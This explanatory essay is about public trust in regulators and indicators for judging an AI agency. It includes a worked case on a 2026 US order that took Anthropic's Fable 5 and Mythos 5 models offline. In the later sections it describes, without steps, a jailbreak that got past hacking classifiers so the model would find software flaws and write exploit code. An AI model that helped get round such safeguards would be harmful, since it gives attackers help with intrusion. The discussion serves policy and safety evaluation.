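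The Bank of England publishes a net satisfaction figure, the share of people satisfied with its work minus the share dissatisfied. The figure was +28 in August 2018 (Bank of England, 2018) and +18 in August 2021 (Bank of England, 2021). It fell to a record low of −21 in August 2023 (FXStreet, *BoE Survey*, 2023), then rose to +4 in August 2024 (Mehta, *BoE Survey*, 2024) and was +2 in August 2025 (Bank of England, 2025). The table shows these figures alongside inflation and the Bank's interest rate in the same months.

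| August of | Net satisfaction | Inflation | Bank's interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +28 | 2.7% | 0.75% |
| 2021 | +18 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | −21 | 6.7% | 5.25% |
| 2024 | +4 | 2.2% | 5% |
| 2025 | +2 | 3.8% | 4% |

Between August 2023 and August 2024, satisfaction rose by 25 points while inflation fell by 4.5 points and the interest rate hardly changed. That suggests people minded the inflation more than the high interest rates the Bank was using to reduce it. But satisfaction was still 24 points lower in August 2024 than in August 2018, even though inflation was also lower. People may still have resented prices that had risen by about a fifth in three years, or mortgages that cost far more than in 2018. Some of the gap may also come from the move to an online survey.

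Satisfaction has stayed near zero since then. AJ Bell's *Consumers expect UK inflation rate to slow in 2026* reports a figure of −1 for November 2025. It was +2 in February 2026 and −2 in May. In both 2026 surveys, 39 percent of people thought the Bank's inflation target was about right. An agency should also ask people about its goal, because they can agree with it and still be unhappy with the results.

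### The Bernanke review

After its forecasting failure, the Bank of England's board of directors hired Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, in 2023 to conduct an outside review. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's recent forecasts had been about as inaccurate as those of other central banks and outside economists. He also found that outdated software took up much of the staff's time and that the Bank's central economic model had serious shortcomings.

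Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them. He advised it to replace the software, study its past errors regularly and publish alternative scenarios of what might go wrong. He also wanted it to drop its fan charts, which showed the range of likely inflation as shaded bands. He thought the public learned little from them.

Falling inflation is a far more plausible cause of the 25-point rise in satisfaction than the review, which came out in the middle of that year and which few people can have heard of. The review was still worth doing, because it gave critics a list of promises to check. But Bernanke had spent years running a central bank and might sympathise with the people he was reviewing, so a panel that included one of the Bank's critics would have been more convincing.

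### Health agencies and party loyalty

KFF, an American health research organisation, has asked people since 2020 whether they trust the CDC for reliable health information. The share who trusted it on the coronavirus fell from 83 percent in April 2020 to 67 percent in September. Over the same period, it fell from 90 to 60 percent among Republicans and from 86 to 74 percent among Democrats.

KFF later asked about vaccine information instead, so the newer figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Trust in the CDC on vaccines was 63 percent in September 2023, 50 percent in September 2025 and 47 percent in January 2026. In the January poll, 55 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans trusted the agency. Trust among Democrats had fallen nine points in four months, after the Trump administration fired the CDC's director and the agency changed its advice on childhood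 vaccines.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, lost public trust before Trump returned to office. In KFF's polls, the share of Americans who trusted it to make the right recommendations fell from 65 percent in June 2023 to 53 percent in January 2025. The CDC lost only five points on the same question.

Americans often trust an agency more when their own party holds the presidency. Gallup's *Americans Lack Confidence in Major Economic Leaders* reports that from 2018 to 2020, under President Trump, an average of 62 percent of Republicans and 48 percent of Democrats had confidence in Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell. Under President Biden, the averages up to 2023 were 28 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Powell held the same job under both presidents, and members of both parties lived through the same inflation.

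The CDC's figures for 2020 don't fit this pattern, since Republicans lost trust in the agency while a Republican was president. Trump was publicly ignoring its advice on masks at the time, and many Republicans may have followed him rather than the government he led.

### Why trust rises and falls

Results best explain whether public support lasts. Gallup concludes that confidence in economic leaders has historically followed the health of the economy. The British figures for 2023 and 2024 fit that pattern, as do those from Czechia, where trust in the central bank recovered from 61 percent in 2023 to 77 percent after inflation came down. The Czech National Bank credits price stability for part of the recovery, though it has an interest in saying so.

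But people also judge an agency by results it is not responsible for. Fewer Americans had confidence in the Fed's chair in April 2012, when inflation was close to the Fed's target, than in April 2021, when inflation was already well above target. They were probably judging the chair on jobs and house prices too. The public may likewise blame an AI agency for layoffs or fake videos that it has no power to prevent.

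Communication has the least support as an explanation. The Fed began announcing its interest rate decisions immediately in 1994, under Greenspan, and holding regular press conferences in 2011, under Bernanke. Yet confidence was much higher in 2001 than in 2012. Better communication may have prevented a larger fall, but clear writing also did little to raise trust in the trials of central bank summaries.

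Ehrmann and his colleagues found that general trust in government matters in Europe. It can also raise trust in an agency that has done nothing special. Lo Nostro reported for Reuters that 52 percent of Europeans trusted the EU in spring 2025, the highest share since 2007. An increase in trust in the ECB at such a time might have little to do with interest rates.

The effect of political attacks is the hardest to judge. Trump criticised Powell in 2018 and 2019, but overall confidence in Powell rose from 45 to 58 percent between 2018 and 2020. In a later Gallup poll, after much fiercer attacks, 44 percent approved of Powell and 36 percent of Trump, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as His Nemesis Tops Popularity Poll*. Kohn thinks Powell won support by ignoring most of the criticism and speaking out once prosecutors became involved. An attack can also lower trust among one party's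 supporters and raise it among the other's, leaving the overall figure almost unchanged.

Attacks on an official may also depend on who appointed them. Richard Stern, a policy analyst quoted in Zawya's *Trump and Warsh's fates are now tied, for better or worse*, called Powell "a really great scapegoat" for Trump. Voters can now hold Trump responsible for Warsh, whom he chose.

These explanations tend to apply at the same time, so national polls cannot properly separate them. In 2022 prices were rising, official forecasts had failed, and politicians were looking for someone to blame. Researchers can partly address this by comparing an agency with a public body that had nothing to do with the event. Suppose trust in a central bank falls by 15 points while trust in the national statistics office falls by 5. A general loss of trust in government then probably explains about 5 of the 15 points,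 and something specific to the central bank explains the other 10. This estimate would be wrong if anger at the central bank had spread to the statistics office.

Comparing supporters of different parties also helps. A change that appears among supporters of every party is more likely to come from results, while one that reverses at each election probably comes from party loyalty. Interviewing people just before and after a single event, as in the Luxembourg study of vaccine suspensions, is better still, but it measures only the short-term effect.

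### When is trust warranted?

The highest figure in Gallup's table is Greenspan's 74 percent in 2001. In October 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, he told Congress that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. People who trusted him in 2001 could not have known that this belief would prove wrong. The CDC's 83 percent in April 2020 is more surprising, because the agency had sent faulty coronavirus tests to laboratories that February and delayed testing in the United States by weeks.

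High trust is evidence that an agency is well run only if badly run agencies seldom have it. Suppose most people trust 80 of every 100 well-run agencies. If they trust only 20 of every 100 badly run ones, learning that people trust an agency quadruples the odds that it is well run. If they trust 70 of every 100 badly run ones, the same news multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. So trust in an agency is warranted only if it would fall when the agency's performance fell.

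An agency can test whether trust depends on how well a regulator works by running a survey that gives one random group a good audit report on a fictional regulator and another group a bad one. If 60 percent of both groups trust the regulator, a trust score of 60 percent is not evidence of how well a regulator works. Real events are a better test but are harder to interpret. Democrats' falling trust in the CDC may be a reasonable response to what the agency did in 2025, or it may reflect dislike of the president. KFF's figures are consistent with both explanations.

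The public can also lose too much trust when a stop turns out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, this was true of half of a careful agency's stops. The public would be punishing good judgment if it abandoned that agency after the first one.

Warsh told senators that a central bank's independence "has to be earned", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate confirms Trump pick Kevin Warsh as next Federal Reserve chair*. Gabriel Makhlouf, the governor of Ireland's central bank, argues that independence must be "earned continuously", and he wants regular reviews even of policies that have worked (Starling Insights' *Trust, Accountability, and Central Bank Independence* (2026)). Both can point to the inflation rate to show whether a central bank is succeeding, but an AI agency would need other measures.

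### Indicators for an AI agency

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught | Of the serious faults known by the end of the year, the share the agency found first | Nobody counts the faults that everyone missed |
| Planted faults found | Outsiders hide known faults in some models and see which ones the testers find | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
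| Forecasts scored | Compare the agency's published probabilities with what happened | Officials may choose easy questions |
| Decisions upheld on review | Court rulings, plus a random sample of unchallenged orders and of decisions not to act | Reviewers may be friendly, or judge with hindsight |
| Response of trust | Ask the diffuse support question before and after each audit, separately by party | Other news may arrive in the same week |

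Planted faults are the most useful of these because they produce a record of the agency's accuracy without waiting for a disaster. Undercover investigators test American airport security in a similar way. According to leaked results in 2015, they got fake weapons or explosives past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. No terrorist had brought down an American airliner since 2001, so anyone who judged the screeners by attacks alone would have thought they were doing well. An AI agency's testers might receive 40 models, 20 of them with a planted fault. If they flagged 16 of the 20 faulty models and 2 of the 20 sound ones, the public would have figures for both missed faults and false alarms.

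Forecasts need a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Suppose the agency gives a 70 percent chance that outside testers will get around a developer's new safeguard within a month. The forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if they do and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if they don't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything averages 0.25. After 100 such forecasts, outsiders would know whether the agency's probabilities deserve attention.

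If an agency had a good Brier score for its forecasts about safeguards, that would be a reason to take its estimate of a 5 percent chance of disaster more seriously than one from officials who had never published a forecast. The score would not prove the estimate right, because rare disasters differ from monthly tests.

Someone other than the agency should choose the forecast questions, plant the faults and publish the scores, as Britain's statistics office measures the inflation that the Bank of England has to control. A national audit office could do this with hired specialists. It should publish the trust figures alongside the scores but set no target for trust, since a target would give the agency a reason to avoid necessary but unpopular orders.

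## A worked case: the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no such record of accuracy when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls the order the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model. Both sides relied on anonymous sources for much of their account, so several important facts are still in dispute.

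### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. A jailbreak is a way around such safeguards.

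Herrera and Nolan and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the events of 11 and 12 June mostly from unnamed sources. The order's wording is better established because Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic's statement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 | Unnamed sources |
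| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic's statement; published letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models go offline | Press reports |
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's engineers travel to Washington for talks, which end without agreement | Mostly unnamed sources |
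| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again | Commerce's letter |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Commerce's letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic's statement |

### Two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had earlier run his AI policy, gave the main public account from the government's side. He wrote on X the next day that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks also said officials had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the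 order once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Unnamed officials went further. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Others said that at least five more companies had contacted the government with concerns. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. They thought a company that had warned about this technology for months should have paused the release at the first credible report of a weakness.

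In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. By its account, the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that testers from the US and British governments and from private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those standards.

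People close to the company added that officials had given no details in the 1 p.m. call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. They said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos when the government asked. The company's side was less consistent about whether officials had cleared the release of Fable 5. One source told Axios that the government had not objected, while a person quoted by the Miami Herald said the government had tested and approved the model. No published document shows whether the government approved the release or simply did not object.

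Sacks and Anthropic may be describing the same phone calls. If a company calls a flaw minor and leaves its model running, it has declined to withdraw the model but has not necessarily refused to fix the flaw. An official could have settled this for later reviewers by sending a two-line request and asking for a written answer.

### How serious was the weakness?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Three of them, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 off the market left criminals able to do everything in the researchers' report with other models.

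But the tests only covered what Amazon's researchers had asked for, and officials also had to consider what else the jailbreak might unlock. According to Fox Business, officials claimed that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic denies this. It says that its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak only unlocked requests within that margin.

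The published evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it came through the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials offered no public evidence for their stronger claim. The weakness was therefore probably minor, but on 12 June officials did not have Anthropic's comparison of models.

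### Did the government leave out its own experts?

Critics claimed that it did. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, with CAISI "only peripherally involved". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

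There is also evidence against the claim. According to Transformer, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. The government also has experts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

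So government experts had probably examined the model, but nothing shows that CAISI assessed Amazon's report in the day between Jassy's call and the letter. After the order, Fall held technical meetings while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to AI models with foreign governments, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A dated evidence file would show who had advised what before the order. The public could not look up CAISI's findings either, because officials had told it to stop publishing its model reviews, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

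### Judging the order, task by task

**Legal authority.** Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the model itself. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release.

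Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. The essay answers that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits the case better but still requires an export.

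Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter, so it had good reason to comply anyway. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

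**Threshold.** There was no published standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials would act. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded safeguards nobody could get around. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls that standard unattainable in practice, and many security specialists agree. If every model fails a standard, officials can stop whichever one they like. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a sort of threshold, but officials had not announced it before they applied it.

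A source at Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes' notice. An official told Axios that talks had already gone on for hours early that day, so the two sides disagree about when the warning came. Customers had no notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned firms that their sales systems and internal tools might be calling the models without their staff knowing.

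Lutnick's letter threatened penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It arrived almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out, which was enough time to write a page of reasons.

**Proportionality.** A jailbreak of Fable 5 hardly justifies including Mythos 5 in the order, because Mythos 5 users already had a version with fewer safeguards and gained little from a way around Fable 5's. Concern about who had access to Mythos 5 would better explain its inclusion, but officials could have addressed that by cutting off particular customers. For Fable 5, they could have told Anthropic to block more requests until it had a fix, although that would have meant refusing more harmless ones. It isn't publicly known whether they considered that option.

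The order deprived people who defend computer systems of one of their best tools. At least 100 AI executives, security specialists and academics protested to the government, according to The National (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undercut the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad. Most ordinary users lost less, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. Anthropic chose to switch the models off for Americans too, and Reddie notes that this may have served a political purpose, but the company's explanation that it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately is plausible.

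The public got its first detailed explanation from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from making the order look foolish. Sacks replied a day later. According to *Grounded*, a newsletter article, the most useful notice for customers was an error message, also written by Anthropic, that directed software developers to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, even though it contained no technical details that could have helped hackers. There was more reason to withhold Amazon's evidence, because a full description of a working jailbreak could help criminals until Anthropic fixed it. Officials could still have disclosed the kind of danger, the number of flaws found and the names of outside reviewers.

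**Conditions for lifting.** The order applied "until further notice". Sacks said a fix would end it, but officials did not say what test the fix had to pass. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. In its letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce also mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The company has since promised officials earlier access to powerful models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for joint research.

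These promises may be sensible, but it is unclear whether they were a condition of lifting the order. If they were, officials used an emergency to obtain promises that had little to do with the jailbreak. When Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. No law required Anthropic to have the model approved.

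**Review.** Kessler answered questions in Congress a month later, in a hearing about his bureau's budget. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* reports that Commerce did not disclose any way to appeal. If the order had followed the timetable that American aviation law sets for emergency orders, a separate body would have decided by 19 June whether the emergency was real. The order against Anthropic stayed in force for 11 days after that date.

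The table gives a better step for each task, with rough guesses at the time it would have taken.

| Task | Better step | Delay to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law written for AI models | None, but months or years of work beforehand |
| Threshold | A published scale for the severity of jailbreaks | None, but months of work beforehand |
| Notice | A written demand to fix or withdraw the model, with the evidence attached | Up to a day, or none if the hearing follows the order |
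| Reasons | One page in the letter | One or two hours |
| Proportionality | A comparison with blocking more requests and cutting off particular customers | A few hours |
| Explanation | Two sentences for the public, naming the replacement model | Less than an hour |
| Secrecy | The letter published at once, and the evidence shown to cleared reviewers | None, since the reviewers can work while the order is in force |
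| Conditions for lifting | A named test and an expiry date 14 days away | About an hour |
| Review | A fast appeal, then an outside investigation | None |

Officials who thought every hour mattered could have skipped the day's notice and still taken most of the other steps that afternoon. With a 14-day limit, the order would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce partly lifted it for Mythos 5. Officials would then have had to explain why Fable 5 should stay offline or let it return about five days sooner than it did. A better process might still have led to a stop on 12 June, since Anthropic thought the weakness minor and officials did not, but the stop would probably have been shorter.

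### What the public thought

On 18 and 19 June, while both models were offline, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the US government and 14 percent chose Anthropic. The other 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

The 56 percent is the most useful figure for an agency. The government had taken away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and after a week of news coverage most Americans still did not feel able to take a side. That may have been sensible, since the government had withheld its reasons and the company was defending its own product.

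Among people who chose, 68 percent trusted the government more. The government's 16-point lead is much too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that people approved of the order. Someone could think that officials are the right people to judge a model's safety and still think they judged this one badly. The question also gave people a choice only between a government and a company, not independent experts, and many people would hesitate to let any company judge its own product.

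In the same survey, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes generally, but only 30 percent trusted it more in this dispute. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may support a power less when a particular government uses it than they do in principle. There is no earlier poll on the same question, so nobody can say whether the order raised or lowered trust.

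### How the order shaped what came next

Other companies had reason to treat the letter as a warning. Later in June OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, only a restricted release. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model before approving it, and that CAISI again played only a small part. An unnamed person had predicted such an effect in Axios, calling the June letter "a de-facto licensing regime". In July Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's scheme for showing models to officials before release. The scheme is officially voluntary, but it is harder for companies to decline now that the bureau has shut down a competitor's product.

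Lawmakers from both parties questioned this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

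Some of the order's harshest critics still want the government to be able to take AI models offline. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post on the website LessWrong, calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been" and denies that there was any jailbreak, but argues that the White House "absolutely needs the ability" to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline. Anthropic said much the same about this power on the night of the shutdown, though its autumn draft bill would leave the decision to a judge.

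The most practical result may be the severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. The published outline does not set a score at which the government should act, which is the decision that most needed a rule in June. People may also not trust the scale because the companies writing it have their own models at stake. In Verasight's June survey, 43 percent thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

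CAISI would be a natural body to apply such a scale, but it has about $15 million this year, while its British counterpart has almost six times as much. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the figure to $20 million and make CAISI harder for an administration to push aside by writing its role into law. Officials could still ignore its findings, because the bill provides only for a study of whether CAISI should have more authority.
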